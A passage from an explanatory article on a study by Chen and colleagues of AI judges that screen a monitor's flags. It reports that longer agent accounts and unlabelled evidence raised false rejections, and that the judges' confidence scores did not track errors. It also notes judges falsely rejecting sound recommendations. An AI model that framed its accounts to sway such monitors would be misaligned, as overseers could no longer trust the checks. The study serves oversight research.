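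Those figures come from a version in which the customer reviews did not say which restaurant they described. The models cited this problem in about 60% of their false rejections. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, that complaint disappeared, and the worst false-rejection rate fell from 96% to 65%. Longer accounts still raised false rejections in three of the five models. When no review confirmed that the restaurant met a requirement, the models sometimes treated the requirement as failed.

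This matters if an organisation uses an AI judge to filter a monitor's flags before people see them. Suppose a longer account raised the judge's false-alarm rate from 39% to 60% in the example queue. The judge would then pass on about 2,100 more harmless flags, which would take an auditor 70 hours to read. The judge's confidence scores may not help filter these out. Qwen3-Next-80B gave an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

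Chen and colleagues found this shift in AI judges and did not test people. Human auditors might also become more suspicious, or a confident account might reassure them. Half of the recommendations were wrong and the evidence was always visible, so the near-perfect detection may not carry over to rare or hidden harm, even for AI judges.

An organisation could test how its auditors react to an agent's account by showing it to some of them and not others, while giving both groups the same planted and harmless records. It doesn't need to wait for the result before labelling the evidence. Each output in a record should show the command that produced it and the file or service it concerns, so that auditors don't have to guess.
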